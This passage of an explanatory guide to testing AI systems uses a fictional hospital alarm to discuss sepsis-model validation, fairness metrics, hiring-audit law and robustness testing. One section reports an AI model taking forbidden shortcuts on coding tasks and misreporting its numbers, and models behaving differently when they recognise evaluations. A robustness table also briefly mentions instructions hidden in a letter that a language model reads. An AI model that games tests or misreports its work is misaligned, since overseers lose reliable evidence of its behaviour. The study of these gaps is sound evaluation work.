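| All, up to discharge | 0.87 | 79% | 16% |
| Only those before the patient met the definition of sepsis | 0.62 | 38% | 8% |
| Only those that also came before any sign of treatment | 0.47 | 20% | 5% |

Every row describes the same model at the same hospital. On the strictest count, the model did slightly worse than chance. Some of the decline may be because little is known about a patient early in a stay, but that is when a warning would help. The fictional hospital can apply the same check by counting only alarms that rang before staff showed any sign of concern, such as ordering an urgent blood test.

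Epic released a new version in 2022, which hospitals can adjust to their own records. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) tested it on 227,091 patient encounters at four health systems. Its AUROC ranged from 0.82 to 0.92, compared with 0.65 to 0.84 for the original version on the same patients. With the threshold set to catch 60% of sepsis cases, its precision was 13% to 26%. Leakage also seems to be a smaller problem. When Dutta and colleagues counted only predictions made before doctors ordered antibiotics or blood cultures, the AUROC hardly changed. It fell from 0.89 to 0.75 when they counted only predictions made before the first order for lactic acid, another blood test for suspected sepsis.

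The new version is clearly better, but its measured performance still depends on how sepsis is defined. Dutta and colleagues compared its scores for 198,494 encounters with three established definitions and got AUROCs of 0.94, 0.89 and 0.85. The margin of error on each figure was about 0.01 or less, so the choice of definition affected the result far more than chance did. A provider that publishes a single figure can pick the definition that gives the best result.

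A label can also put the onset of sepsis too late. In *Sepsis prediction models are trained on labels that diverge from clinician-recommended treatment*, 153 clinicians read descriptions of real cases and recommended starting antibiotics an average of seven hours before the onset given by Sepsis-3, the definition Epic used to train the new version of its model. At one of the four health systems, correct alerts came a median of 1.9 hours before that onset, about five hours too late by these clinicians' judgement. The same alerts still came a median of 1.4 hours before the hospital's doctors placed their first orders for suspected sepsis, so doctors on a busy ward seem to act later than doctors reading about a case.

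Test results also depend on what the tester counts as one case. Tuttle and colleagues found an AUROC of 0.86 when they counted each hospital stay once, by its highest relevant score, but only 0.62 when they assessed the predictions hour by hour. False alerts per correct alert rose from 6 to 24. The fictional hospital counts each admission once, so its 44% precision does not show what share of the calls a nurse receives in a shift will be worth answering.

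### Testing in the place of use

The disagreement over Epic's original model was partly about location, since Epic had tested it at three sites. *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support* (Patel, Crusco and colleagues, 2026) combined results covering 922,754 patients and found an average AUROC of 0.65. In one group of nine hospitals, the AUROC ranged from 0.54 to 0.72. The University of Michigan's *Epic sepsis model’s ability to predict depends on hospital factors* reports that the model did worse at hospitals with more sepsis, more cancer patients and more patients with several illnesses.

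Thresholds do not transfer well between hospitals either. Among the health systems that Wong and colleagues studied in 2026, one had to set the threshold at 14 out of 100 to catch 60% of cases with the new version, and another had to set it at 37. A hospital that copied the wrong threshold could miss many more patients or overwhelm its nurses with alerts.

Local routines also affect what a sensitivity of 60% means. The new version gives no reliable score in the first hour until a blood count is available, so the researchers excluded patients who developed sepsis before then. At the University of Michigan, these were 30% of all patients with sepsis. Counting them as missed lowers the sensitivity there from 60% to about 42%.

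Some models do perform well outside the health system they came from. *Evaluating sepsis watch generalizability through multisite external validation* (Valan, Prakash and colleagues, 2025) tested a sepsis model from Duke University's health system in a community health system's emergency departments and found an AUROC between 0.906 and 0.960. Providers' figures are not always inflated. Epic's deterioration index, a real counterpart of the fictional alarm, averaged 0.79 in Patel and colleagues' analysis, almost the same as the 0.80 in Epic's own tests, though results at individual sites ranged from 0.63 to 0.85.

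Epic told the journalist Vaidya that the analysis mostly covers its first-generation models, and that the case for local validation matches its own advice to customers. The first point is fair, but according to Epic, more than 100 organisations were still using the original sepsis model in August 2025.

Local tests can also mislead. At the four health systems, doctors could see the new version's alerts. An alert may prompt a doctor to order blood cultures and antibiotics, which are part of the definition of sepsis. The alert can therefore make a patient more likely to be recorded as having sepsis, which makes the model look more accurate than it is. Wong and colleagues found no rise in recorded sepsis, so a large effect is unlikely. Dutta and colleagues avoided this problem by hiding the model's scores from staff.

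### AI models as graders

Suppose the fictional hospital also wants a language model to write discharge summaries, and uses a second AI model to check them for serious errors. Before trusting this grader, the hospital has doctors assess a sample of the same summaries without seeing the grader's results.

In a sample of 1,000 summaries, the doctors find serious errors in 50. The hospital should calculate the grader's sensitivity and false alarm rate. Simple agreement with the doctors would be as misleading as accuracy was for the alarm, because a grader that approved every summary would score 95%. If the grader flags 40 of the 50 bad summaries and 95 of the 950 good ones, its sensitivity is 80% and its false alarm rate is 10%. It flags 13.5% of all summaries, nearly three times the true error rate of 5%.

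Once the hospital knows these two rates, it can correct the grader's totals:

true error rate = (share flagged − false alarm rate) / (sensitivity − false alarm rate)

If the grader flags 17% of the next 20,000 summaries, the best estimate of the error rate is (0.17 − 0.10) / (0.80 − 0.10), or 10%. This estimate depends on the grader's sensitivity, which was measured on 50 bad summaries and has a margin of error of 11 points. The hospital has to measure the sensitivity again if it changes the grader, the grader's instructions or the model that writes the summaries.

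Doctors must compare the summaries with the patients' notes, since a fluent summary can look right when it isn't. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, a LessWrong post by peralice (November 2026), describes a human check that nearly failed in this way. peralice tested whether Anthropic's model Claude Fable 5.2 cheats on programming tasks, and the automated graders marked some solutions as cheating. After skimming what the model had written about these solutions, peralice thought the graders were wrong. A closer look at the code showed that the model had misreported the numbers it used, so the graders had been right. If the hospital's doctors check as hastily, they may record correct grades as errors and misjudge which cases the grader can be trusted with.

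### Does behaviour in a test predict behaviour in use?

The alarm gives a set of readings the same score in a test as on the ward, but a language model's output depends on all the text it receives, including clues that the situation is a test. If an AI agent behaves differently when its input contains such clues, even 30,000 test cases without a failure put an upper limit only on its failure rate in tests.

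Developers now report such signs in their system cards, which describe a new model's abilities and risks. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) discusses the card for Claude Mythos 5.2. Anthropic used interpretability tools to examine the model's internal activity during simulated audits, and an AI judge scored each transcript. In 43% of the transcripts, the judge concluded that the model had treated the situation as a test and that this had shaped a substantive choice. The figures for three earlier models were between 32% and 36%. *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to ‘game’ safety tests* (Chow, 2026) reports a similar trend in Chinese models, which a research lab found went from almost never recognising tests to near the American level within months.

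These figures show how often recognition seems to matter, but not what difference it makes. cheema's main criticism is that the card gives little or no estimate of whether recognition made the model behave better or worse, or by how much. The 43% also comes from an AI grader, so it is subject to that grader's weaknesses.

Experiments that change what the model is told give more direct evidence, but their results differ. peralice added one line to a task, saying that it was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. With that line, Fable 5.2 took a forbidden shortcut in 7% of runs, down from 34%, while the rate for its predecessor, Fable 5.1, fell only from 57% to 53%. This suggests that Fable 5.2 would look much more honest in a test it recognises as one than it is in use. The result comes from a single artificial task and a few days' work, and peralice calls it very tentative.

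*Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026), from OpenAI, found the opposite gap. It compared how six models responded to warnings, restrictions and obstacles in safety tests and in comparable real use, and all six did worse in the tests. Telling a model that it was being tested made no significant difference, but telling it the purpose of the test shifted its results substantially, in one direction when the purpose given was correct and in the other when it was incorrect. The gap between tests and real use was largest for the models that most often stated a wrong purpose for the test.

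The results of the two experiments may be compatible, despite appearances. The line that peralice added mentioned a test and also hinted at its purpose by stating that the benchmark measured behaviour. If the purpose is what matters, both results make sense. But the models and tasks also differed, so this is only a guess.

Since the error can go either way, an organisation has to measure it rather than assume that an AI agent will be somewhat worse in use. A hospital testing an agent that orders blood tests could use real past cases rather than invented patients called "Test Patient 1", and run some of them with and without a line stating the purpose of the evaluation. After launch, it could compare the agent's error rate in the first weeks with the rate in the evaluation, counting errors in the same way. OpenAI has started to track this gap for its own models, but a deployer needs its own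 comparison because the clues that give away a test depend on how the deployer built it.

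## Fairness: which differences between groups to measure

The hospital's alarm catches a smaller share of the deteriorating patients in group B than in group A, but it rings for the same share of stable patients in both. Someone worried about missed patients could call the alarm unfair to group B, while someone worried about needless alarms would see no difference. *Fair prediction with disparate impact* (Chouldechova, 2017) points out that fairness is a social and ethical concept, not a statistical one. A hospital therefore has to decide what should be equal between groups before it can test whether the alarm is fair.

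### Three definitions and the moral claims behind them

In the formulas below, P is a probability and the vertical bar means "among".

Equal selection rates mean that the system flags the same share of each group:

P(alarm | group A) = P(alarm | group B)

The moral claim is that groups should receive a benefit, or bear a burden, in proportion to their size. Chouldechova finds this well suited to jobs and university admissions, where the law may require it, but hard to justify for predicting who will commit another crime.

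Equal error rates mean that the system has the same sensitivity and the same false alarm rate in each group:

P(alarm | deteriorated, group A) = P(alarm | deteriorated, group B)

P(alarm | stable, group A) = P(alarm | stable, group B)

The claim here is that people in the same situation should face the same risk of error. A patient in group B who is about to deteriorate has done nothing to deserve a lower chance of being noticed.

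Equal precision means that an alarm is equally likely to be correct in each group:

P(deteriorated | alarm, group A) = P(deteriorated | alarm, group B)

Under this criterion, an alarm should mean the same thing for everyone, so that a nurse has no reason to take it more seriously in one group than in another. Calibration applies the same idea to scores. If the model gives some patients a 30% chance of deteriorating, 30% of them should deteriorate, in both group A and group B.

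A score can be calibrated for both groups and still produce unequal precision. Suppose the alarm rings for scores of 30% and 60%. If half of group A's alarms come from each score, 45% of them will be correct. If 90% of group B's alarms come from the lower score, only 33% will be correct.

The hospital's results look different under each definition.

| | How to calculate it | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|---|
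| Selection rate | Alarms / all patients | 1,360 / 8,000 = 17% | 260 / 2,000 = 13% |
| Sensitivity | Caught / all who deteriorated | 640 / 800 = 80% | 70 / 100 = 70% |
| False alarm rate | False alarms / all who stayed stable | 720 / 7,200 = 10% | 190 / 1,900 = 10% |
| Precision | Caught / alarms | 640 / 1,360 = 47% | 70 / 260 = 27% |

### The four-fifths rule

The alarm rings for group B at 0.76 times the rate for group A, a ratio that would be a warning sign for an American employer. *Auditing the Audits* (Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues, 2025) quotes the four-fifths rule from federal guidelines, under which a selection rate below four-fifths of the highest group's rate generally counts as evidence of adverse impact. The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), which enforces federal law on discrimination at work, has called the rule "merely a rule of thumb".

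The rule fits the hospital badly, because patients in group B deteriorate half as often as those in group A. A perfect alarm would ring for 10% of group A and 5% of group B, so its ratio would be 0.5, much worse than 0.76. The hospital could reach 0.8 by ringing the alarm for another 12 stable patients in group B, which would help nobody. Equal selection rates make more sense for jobs, because an employer never finds out how well rejected applicants would have done the job, and its records of past hires may reflect discrimination.

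The rule's legal status in the US is now uncertain. In June 2026, the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel (2026) concluded that the guidelines containing it rest on an unconstitutional reading of Title VII, the federal law against employment discrimination. The guidelines can make employers liable for unequal outcomes regardless of intent, and the Justice Department argues that this pressured employers to discriminate by race. Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance* reports that a proposal to rescind the guidelines has gone to the White House for review. Title VII has not changed, and private plaintiffs and state agencies can still enforce its provisions on unequal outcomes, according to the National Law Review.

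### Why the measures cannot all be equal

If the provider improves the alarm until it also catches 80% of the deteriorating patients in group B, without any more false alarms, the error rates become equal. But the alarm then rings for 270 patients in group B, of whom 80 deteriorate, so its precision there is 30%, compared with 47% in group A. The ratio of selection rates is 0.79, still just below four-fifths.

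The differences that remain come from the base rates. Chouldechova gives an identity that links them to the other measures:

false alarm rate = base rate / (1 − base rate) × (1 − precision) / precision × sensitivity

It follows from counting patients. The alarm catches a share of the group equal to the base rate times the sensitivity. For every patient it catches, there are (1 − precision) / precision false alarms. Multiplying these two quantities gives false alarms as a share of the whole group. Dividing that by the share of patients who stay stable, 1 − base rate, gives the false alarm rate.

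For group A, the formula gives a false alarm rate of 0.10 / 0.90 × 0.53 / 0.47 × 0.80, or 10%. If the alarm had the same precision and sensitivity in group B, where the base rate is 5%, its false alarm rate would have to be 4.7%. So when base rates differ, an imperfect alarm can have the same value in both groups for two of the three measures (precision, sensitivity and false alarm rate), but not all three.

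The identity explains a dispute about COMPAS, the rearrest score used in US courts. ProPublica found that Black defendants who did not reoffend were nearly twice as likely as white defendants who did not reoffend to have been rated high-risk. Northpointe, the company behind COMPAS, replied that a high-risk rating was equally precise for both groups. Chouldechova examined 6,150 defendants from the same data and found support for both claims. Since 51% of the Black defendants and 39% of the white defendants reoffended, ratings with equal precision had to have unequal error rates.

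Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016) proved a similar result for scores in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*. They required a score to be calibrated within each group and to have the same average across groups, both among people who have the condition and among people who do not. They showed that a score can meet all of these requirements only if it predicts perfectly or the groups have equal base rates.

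A short calculation shows why. If the scores are calibrated, a group's average score equals its base rate, p. Let x be the average score of the patients who deteriorate and y the average score of those who stay stable. Then p = px + (1 − p)y, which rearranges to:

y / (1 − x) = p / (1 − p)

If x and y are the same in both groups, the left side is too, so the base rates must be equal. The only exception is x = 1 and y = 0, where every prediction is perfect.

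The proof applies equally to risk scores produced by computers and to risks estimated by doctors and judges. Kleinberg and colleagues also proved that a score can come close to meeting all the conditions only if it is close to perfect or the base rates are close to equal. The conflict can therefore be small. If 9% of group B deteriorated instead of 5%, equal error rates would give precisions of 47% and 44%, a difference few nurses would notice.

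### Choosing by the harm at stake

A practical response is to equalise whichever error does the most damage. Chouldechova calculates the effect of unequal false alarm rates under a simple sentencing policy, in which people rated high-risk receive a longer penalty than everyone else. Among people who would not reoffend, the average difference in penalty between two groups equals the gap between the two penalties multiplied by the gap in false alarm rates. If the penalties were three years and one year, and the false alarm rates 40% and 20%, people who would not reoffend would serve nearly five months longer on average in the group with the higher rate.

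An alarm brings help instead of punishment, so the worse error is to miss a patient, and the hospital's fairness criterion therefore concerns sensitivity.

The precision gap still matters. In group B, 73% of the alarms are false, compared with 53% in group A. Nurses who notice this may respond more slowly to patients in group B, even when the alarm is correct. Care would then be unequal even though the alarm's sensitivity is the same for both groups, and only a test that includes the nurses could detect this.

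People choosing a measure by harm can still disagree about how bad each harm is. In estimates that Chouldechova cites, missing a reoffender is from 2.6 to more than 15 times as harmful as wrongly flagging someone. A defendant and a victim of crime may reject the whole range for opposite reasons. But they would be arguing about the consequences for people, which is better than arguing about whether precision or sensitivity is the correct measure of fairness.

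### When the labels are biased

All of these measures depend on accurate records of who deteriorated or reoffended. COMPAS was tested against new arrests, which are an imperfect record of crime. If the police arrest members of one group more readily for the same behaviour, part of the difference between 51% and 39% comes from policing. The impossibility results would still hold for arrests, but they would not show that a fair prediction of crime is impossible.

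A well-known case of a biased label comes from US health care. In 2019, Ziad Obermeyer and colleagues examined a commercial algorithm that health systems used to choose patients for extra care. It predicted each patient's future medical costs, on the assumption that sicker patients cost more. But the health system spent less on Black patients than on equally sick white patients, so Black patients were considerably sicker than white patients with the same score. The researchers calculated that correcting this would raise the share of Black patients among those receiving extra help from about 18% to 47%.

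A standard fairness test could have missed the problem because the score was well calibrated for cost. Black and white patients with the same score went on to cost about the same. But the score was a bad measure of need, which the researchers could see only because they also had data on patients' illnesses.

The hospital could have a similar problem. Suppose it records a patient as having deteriorated only if doctors moved the patient to intensive care, and doctors moved patients in group B less readily. Perhaps 150 patients in group B deteriorated, but only 100 were recorded. If the alarm rang for 20 of the other 50, its true sensitivity in group B is 90 out of 150, or 60%. The test measured 70% and counted those 20 correct alarms as false.

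To check for this, the hospital has to compare the label with something that depends less on the decision to move a patient. For example, doctors could review a sample of notes from both groups without knowing which patients went to intensive care.

### Chance and the ten-point gap

Even if the labels are right, the hospital's test leaves much uncertainty about the gap in sensitivity. The margin of error has to combine the uncertainty in both groups:

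1.96 × √(0.8 × 0.2 / 800 + 0.7 × 0.3 / 100) = 9.4 percentage points

The 95% confidence interval for the gap therefore runs from about 0.6 to 19.4 points. The hospital's criterion allows at most 5 points, so the test does not show whether the true gap exceeds the limit. The gap could be negligible or nearly four times the limit. If the hospital tested four times as many admissions and got the same percentages, the interval would shrink to between 5.3 and 14.7 points, just enough to show that the gap exceeds the limit.

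The test was also too small to show that the alarm was fair. Even if the alarm had caught exactly 80% in both groups, the margin of error would have been 8.3 points, so a gap of more than 5 points would still have been possible.

Because the harm is a missed patient, the hospital should again require proof that the gap is small enough. An alarm with an inconclusive result would then fail, whereas it would pass if the hospital required proof that the gap is too large.

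### Missing group data and overlapping groups

A system can treat groups differently even if its inputs do not include race, sex or other group data. The fictional alarm uses only pulse, blood pressure and laboratory results, yet it performs worse in group B. Some organisations avoid recording group data and assume that this prevents such differences, but testers need the data in their records to find them.

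Other information can reveal a person's group. *Fairness Beyond Anonymization?* (2026) examined German résumés written by language models and concluded that anonymisation may not fully prevent this. German often marks gender in its grammar, as in *Lehrer* and *Lehrerin* for male and female teachers, so a résumé may still reveal the applicant's gender after the name is deleted.

The simplest remedy is to ask people which group they belong to and use the answers only for testing. EU law permits this under certain conditions, even for sensitive data. Testers can also estimate people's groups, for example from surnames and addresses, but mistakes make the comparison less accurate. If one in five patients in each estimated group belonged to the other, a gap of ten percentage points in sensitivity would appear as six.

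When only some of the data is missing, testers can calculate the best and worst cases. Gerchick and colleagues did this for selection rates by assuming that everyone whose group was unknown belonged to the group in question, and that the system had selected either all of them or none. The hospital can apply the same method to sensitivity. If another 40 patients whose group was unknown had deteriorated, the alarm's sensitivity in group B could be anywhere from 50% (70 of 140) to 79% (110 of 140). These extremes are unlikely, but they show how much a small number of missing group labels can matter when a group is small.

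Groups also overlap, so a system can treat men and women equally on average, and groups A and B equally on average, but still do worse for some combinations of sex and group. Suppose an alarm for deteriorating patients catches 85% of cases among women in group A and men in group B, but 65% among men in group A and women in group B. If each of the four combinations has the same number of cases, comparing by sex alone or by group alone shows 75% on both sides.

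Testing combinations of characteristics, such as sex and age, soon leaves too few cases in each group. Only 100 patients in group B deteriorated, and perhaps a dozen of them were women over 75. Each extra comparison also adds another chance of a false finding. If a tester makes 20 comparisons between groups that do not differ, on average one will look significant at the usual 5% level.

Artificial cases can help where real ones are scarce. *Applications of Risk Science to AI Fairness Evaluation* (2026) re-analyses a 2024 experiment by Wilson and Caliskan on bias by race and gender combined. Three language models scored sets of 80 equally qualified candidates against job descriptions, producing about nine million data points. No hospital could gather data on as many real patients for every combination of race and gender, but a plausible résumé is much easier to invent than a plausible course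 of an illness.

### Testing language models with paired résumés

Fairness tests of language models often change one detail and compare the answers. Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026), in *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, took the method from experiments in which researchers sent invented applications to real employers. They gave 14 language models pairs of candidates for about 6,000 real US job postings. The candidates in each pair had the same education, work history, age and gender, but one had a name common among Black Americans and the other a name common among white Americans. The model had to answer yes or no to whether to call the candidate.

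Only pairs with different answers reveal a preference. GPT-3.5-turbo, released in 2023, gave different answers for 1,396 of 24,024 pairs. It chose only the white-sounding name in 953 pairs and only the Black-sounding name in 443. The difference of 510 pairs is 2.12% of all pairs. An earlier experiment with large US employers found a gap of 1.6 percentage points, also favouring white-sounding names.

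Nine of the 13 later models favoured Black-sounding names, by up to 3.01 points, and the other four showed no clear gap. Gender followed a similar pattern, with GPT-3.5-turbo favouring men by 1.92 points and most later models favouring women. The largest gender gap was 5.80 points. GPT-5.4-mini, from March 2026, showed no significant gap by race or gender.

Gao and colleagues suggest that training after 2023 first overcorrected the old bias and then moved towards neutrality. This fits their results, but they did not test it, and they included only one model from 2023. A model that favours a group that has suffered discrimination still treats identical candidates unequally. In practice, an employer cannot infer the size or direction of a model's bias from a test of an older version or from common beliefs about AI.

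The size of the test matters too. *Fast, Cheap, and Fair?* (2026) compared JEV, a specialised recruitment model, with general language models on 572 English CVs and 11 job descriptions. JEV was up to 33 times faster, but small biases remained, particularly in response to names. The test used only two names for each group, so it is hard to tell whether a model responded to the group or to a particular name. According to the paper, its results do not certify any model as fair for hiring.

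Paired tests also have a limit that adding more names does not fix. *PopResume* (2026) argues that they can reveal a disparity but not how it arises, and that inserting a group signal, such as a name, into a résumé breaks the usual links between the group and the rest of the résumé. For example, a model that rejects applicants with a career break will treat "Emily" and "Greg" alike if neither résumé has one, but it will still reject more women if women take more breaks.

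The hospital's alarm would pass a paired test perfectly despite its ten-point gap, because the patient's group is not an input and changing it would not affect the alarm. An organisation needs paired tests to find out whether a system responds to the group itself, and it also needs to compare results for real people to find out whether the groups fare differently.

### What New York City's audits found

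New York City's Local Law 144, in force since July 2023, was the first law to require bias audits of commercial hiring software. An employer that uses such software must hire an independent auditor every year, publish a summary of the results and tell applicants about the software. The audit reports either the selection rate or the share of people scoring above the median, by sex, by race and by the combination of both. It also divides each group's rate by the highest group's rate, which gives the ratio used in the four-fifths rule. The law sets no minimum ratio, so an employer that publishes a ratio of 0.3 can still comply.

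For *Null Compliance* (2024), 155 students checked 391 employers and found audit reports from only 18 and notices to applicants from only 13. This does not show that the others broke the law, because the law covers only software that replaces human judgement or weighs more than any other factor. Employers decide for themselves whether their software fits that description. Two employers can use the same product and only one of them may have to audit it. An outsider who finds no audit therefore cannot tell whether the employer has broken the law, falls outside it or uses no such software, which the study calls "null compliance".

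Employers also have a reason not to publish their audits. Fines can reach $1,500 per violation per day, or $547,500 over a year, but a published audit with bad results could help someone bring a much more expensive discrimination case. Gao and colleagues report that in June 2026 a federal judge ruled that Workday, which sells screening software, must face class-action claims that its algorithms discriminated against Black applicants, women and older workers.

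The published audits therefore probably show better results than audits as a whole, yet Gerchick and colleagues found at least one ratio below 0.8 in 53% of the 116 they collected. All of the low ratios came from comparisons by race or by race and sex combined, so an audit by sex alone would have missed them. Earlier researchers had found that 96% of the ratios in 13 reports exceeded 0.8. The two findings are compatible because those reports contained about 30 ratios each, so if 4% were low, there was on average about one low ratio per report.

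Missing data makes the results less reliable. In 83% of the audits, some applicants had no recorded race or sex, and in several audits they outnumbered the applicants with complete data. Using best and worst cases, Gerchick and colleagues calculated that 70% of the ratios could fall below 0.8. If the applicants with missing data resembled the others in race and sex, 28% of the ratios could still fall below 0.8.

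The law lets auditors combine data from several employers, so an employer may rely on an audit that includes none of its own applicants. It also allows invented test data when there are too few real records. Some auditors used a random number generator to produce the scores, which will show roughly equal treatment of every group whatever the software does.

The city has done little to catch such problems. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) summarises a review in which the New York State Comptroller called enforcement "ineffective". City officials had checked the published audits of 32 companies and found one problem, while the Comptroller's staff found at least 17 potential problems in the same audits. When the Comptroller's staff called the city's hotline about hiring software, 75% of their calls never reached the responsible agency.

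Enforcement may become stricter. The agency agreed to most of the Comptroller's recommendations, and WilmerHale's *Don't Try This in New York City* (2026) reports that the agency now has more money, more staff and a new interest in algorithmic decisions. Both accounts come from law firms that advise employers on compliance and so have some incentive to make the risk sound serious.

### Fixes and their costs

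The quickest fix for the hospital would be to lower the alarm's threshold for group B. Suppose this raised sensitivity in group B from 70% to 80% and the false alarm rate from 10% to 16%. The alarm would catch ten more patients but produce 114 more false alarms, and its precision for the group would fall from 27% to 21%. The alarm would also need each patient's group as an input. Doctors already use different limits for children and adults, but an employer that set a lower threshold for one race could face a lawsuit.

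The hospital could instead narrow the gap by making the alarm worse for group A. Raising the threshold there until sensitivity fell to 75% would cut the gap to 5 points, which meets the fairness criterion. But the alarm would then miss another 40 patients in group A without catching any more in group B. The hospital's separate criterion for overall sensitivity rules this out, because it requires 75% and the alarm would catch only 670 of 900 patients, or 74%.

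*Evaluation-driven approach to building safe, fair and reliable AI* also mentions retraining the model on balanced data. This can help if the model performs badly in group B because its training data included too few of those patients. But the hospital needs the provider's cooperation and enough good records. It then has to repeat all its tests, because retraining may change the results for group A. If the balancing also changes how common deterioration is in the training data, the scores will not match the real risks until someone recalibrates them.

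Retraining on more records does not help if the label is biased, because the model will learn the bias more precisely. Obermeyer and colleagues showed that the algorithm that selected patients for extra care was much fairer to Black patients when it predicted health instead of cost. A new label can be expensive because someone has to define, collect and check it, whereas every hospital already has costs in its billing system.

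Before choosing a fix, the hospital should find out why the alarm misses more patients in group B. Perhaps doctors order fewer blood tests for them, so the model has less data. Ordering more tests would cost money and take staff time, but it could raise sensitivity in group B without causing more false alarms or worsening care for group A. Better information can reduce both missed patients and false alarms, whereas changing the threshold reduces one by increasing the other.

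## Robustness: performance when conditions change

The alarm uses blood results, which the laboratory delivers late on busy nights. To measure the effect, the hospital reruns the alarm on the same 10,000 admissions with every blood result delayed by four hours. The alarm catches 612 of the 900 patients who deteriorated, or 68%, compared with 710 when results arrive on time. The hospital's pass mark for late results is 70%, so the alarm fails.

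Chance could explain the two-point shortfall, since the 95% confidence interval runs from 65% to 71%. But if the lower end of the interval has to meet the target, as it should when the errors are missed patients, the alarm would have needed to catch about 73%. The evidence that the delay makes the alarm worse is much stronger, because both runs used the same patients.

### What robustness means

A system is robust if its performance stays within a stated limit over a stated range of conditions. The hospital's criterion included a limit but left the range vague, because "late" could mean ten minutes or a whole day. The hospital therefore had to set the delay in advance, like the pass mark, and it chose four hours because its laboratory is rarely slower than that.

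The limit also depends on the measure. Late results may make the alarm ring less often, so false alarms fall along with correct ones and precision hardly changes. A provider could then truthfully say that the alarm's precision is robust to late results, even though the alarm misses another 98 patients.

Tamponi, Prunkl and colleagues (2025), in *Lost in Vagueness*, call these two choices "robustness of what" and "robustness to what". They cite a standard for neural networks that describes robustness as maintaining performance under any circumstances, which no system can do. They also compare two studies of models that detect disease in medical images. In one, researchers tested a kidney cancer model against six methods of altering an image to fool it. In the other, researchers trained a tuberculosis model on chest X-rays from a hospital in Shenzhen and tested it on American X-rays. Good results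 on the American X-rays would not show whether someone could fool the tuberculosis model on purpose.

Testers can report a loss of performance in several ways. *Machine Learning Testing* (2019), a survey, defines robustness by the difference between a system's correctness with and without a disturbance. For the late blood results, that difference is 11 percentage points. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) uses the ratio instead, which is 612/710, or 0.86. Testers also need a pass mark for the performance itself, because an alarm that caught 30% of patients in all conditions would get a perfect score on both measures.

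### Five kinds of change

| What changes | Example in the hospital | Test |
|---|---|---|
| The usual data (distribution shift) | A new laboratory kit gives higher values for the same blood | Use records from later periods and other sites |
| The quality of the inputs | A sensor slips off, or blood results arrive late | Inject faults into good records |
| The situation, to a rare one | An accident brings in 40 patients within an hour | Simulate it |
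| The behaviour of people who want the system to fail | Someone hides instructions in a letter that a language model reads | Have skilled testers attack the system |
| The output, although the task is the same | A language model summarises the same notes differently each time | Repeat and reword the inputs |

The same sensor reading can have different causes. A pulse of zero may mean that the sensor has slipped off or that the patient's heart has stopped. An alarm that discards every zero as a fault will do well in a test of faulty sensors but miss patients whose hearts have stopped, so the hospital has to test the alarm in both situations.

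Late results can also be a fault or a shift. One slow night is a fault, but if the laboratory moves to another building and every result takes longer, the usual data has changed. *Validation is not enough* classifies such changes in the timing and availability of data as workflow-induced drift.

### Later periods and other sites

Developers often pick test records at random from the same collection as the training records. This hides distribution shift, because both sets come from the same months and wards. To look for shift, a tester holds back the most recent records for testing or breaks the results down by date. If the alarm caught 82% of patients in the older half of the hospital's records and 76% in the newer half, the overall figure of 79% would already overstate its performance at launch.

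Shift can come from changes that seem to have nothing to do with AI. *A global log for medical AI* (2025) describes a model at Clalit Health Services, an Israeli health organisation, that predicts which chronic patients are likely to need hospital care so that nurses can follow them up. In March 2023, Clalit switched to a new kit for measuring LDH, a blood enzyme that is one of the model's inputs. The recorded values gradually shifted, and Clalit's monitoring detected this in the middle of the year. A test before launch could have shown how much the model depended on LDH, even though it could not have included the new kit. The fictional hospital can measure this kind of dependence by raising every value of one blood test by 10% and counting how many catches its model loses.

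The COVID-19 pandemic caused a more abrupt shift. Early in the pandemic, a widely used sepsis model began to raise more alerts, according to *Performance Drift in a Nationally Deployed Population Health Risk Algorithm*. The extra alerts probably disrupted care or took up emergency teams' time.

Moving a model to another site often lowers its performance too. In *The Impact of Evaluation Strategy on Sepsis Prediction Model Performance Metrics*, researchers trained sepsis models on American intensive care records and tested them on records from Berlin. The AUROC was lower on the Berlin records than on American test records, by 0.11 for predictions six hours ahead and by 0.08 for predictions one hour ahead.

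A much larger fall shows why testers should change one thing at a time. *Calibration, Uncertainty Communication, and Deployment Readiness in CKD Risk Prediction* (2026) tested five models that predict kidney disease. All five had a perfect AUROC of 1.00 on data like their training data, but scored between 0.48 and 0.58 on a second group of patients, which is about as good as guessing. The disease was much less common in the second group, and seven of the models' 24 inputs were missing altogether. The test does not show which difference caused the fall. Deleting the same seven inputs from the original test data would have helped to separate their effects. The researchers meant the test as an illustration, not an estimate of performance in a clinic.

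### Injected faults and metamorphic tests

In a fault-injection test, the tester takes good records with known outcomes, adds a fault of a stated kind and size, and runs the system again. Trying several sizes shows whether performance falls gradually or suddenly. The alarm catches 700 of the 900 patients with a one-hour delay, 671 (75%) with a two-hour delay, and 612 with a four-hour delay. Its performance holds up under short delays but falls quickly under longer ones.

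The hospital should also inject faults into the whole system, for example by disconnecting the laboratory feed in a test copy and checking that the screen does not keep showing yesterday's score.

Metamorphic tests, which check how outputs relate to each other, can cover cases where nobody knows the right score. Some changes to a patient's record should not change the score, such as moving every date by exactly a week or sending the same blood result twice. Others should move the score in a known direction. For example, the score should be higher if the patient's blood pressure is 80 instead of 110 and everything else is the same. The blood pressure test would catch a broken alarm that gives every patient the same score.

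A doctor has to approve each relation, because a plausible one can be false. The rule "a higher pulse means a higher score" is reasonable between 90 and 140 beats a minute, but not between 35 and 60, because a pulse of 35 can be dangerously slow. A tester who applied the rule everywhere would report some of the alarm's correct scores as errors.

### Simulation and attack

The 10,000 past admissions may not include a major accident. The hospital can simulate one by feeding the records of 40 invented patients into a test copy of the software within an hour. This shows whether the software keeps up, whether it mixes up patients' results, and how many alerts each nurse receives. The simulation is weaker evidence of accuracy, because invented patients deteriorate only in ways their creator thought of.

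How much adversarial testing a system needs depends on who would gain from its failure. Tamponi and colleagues note that protection against attacks is crucial for self-driving cars but not necessarily for a model that forecasts the spread of a virus. Criminals profit when they get past a bank's fraud model, but few people have a reason to fool a hospital ward alarm.

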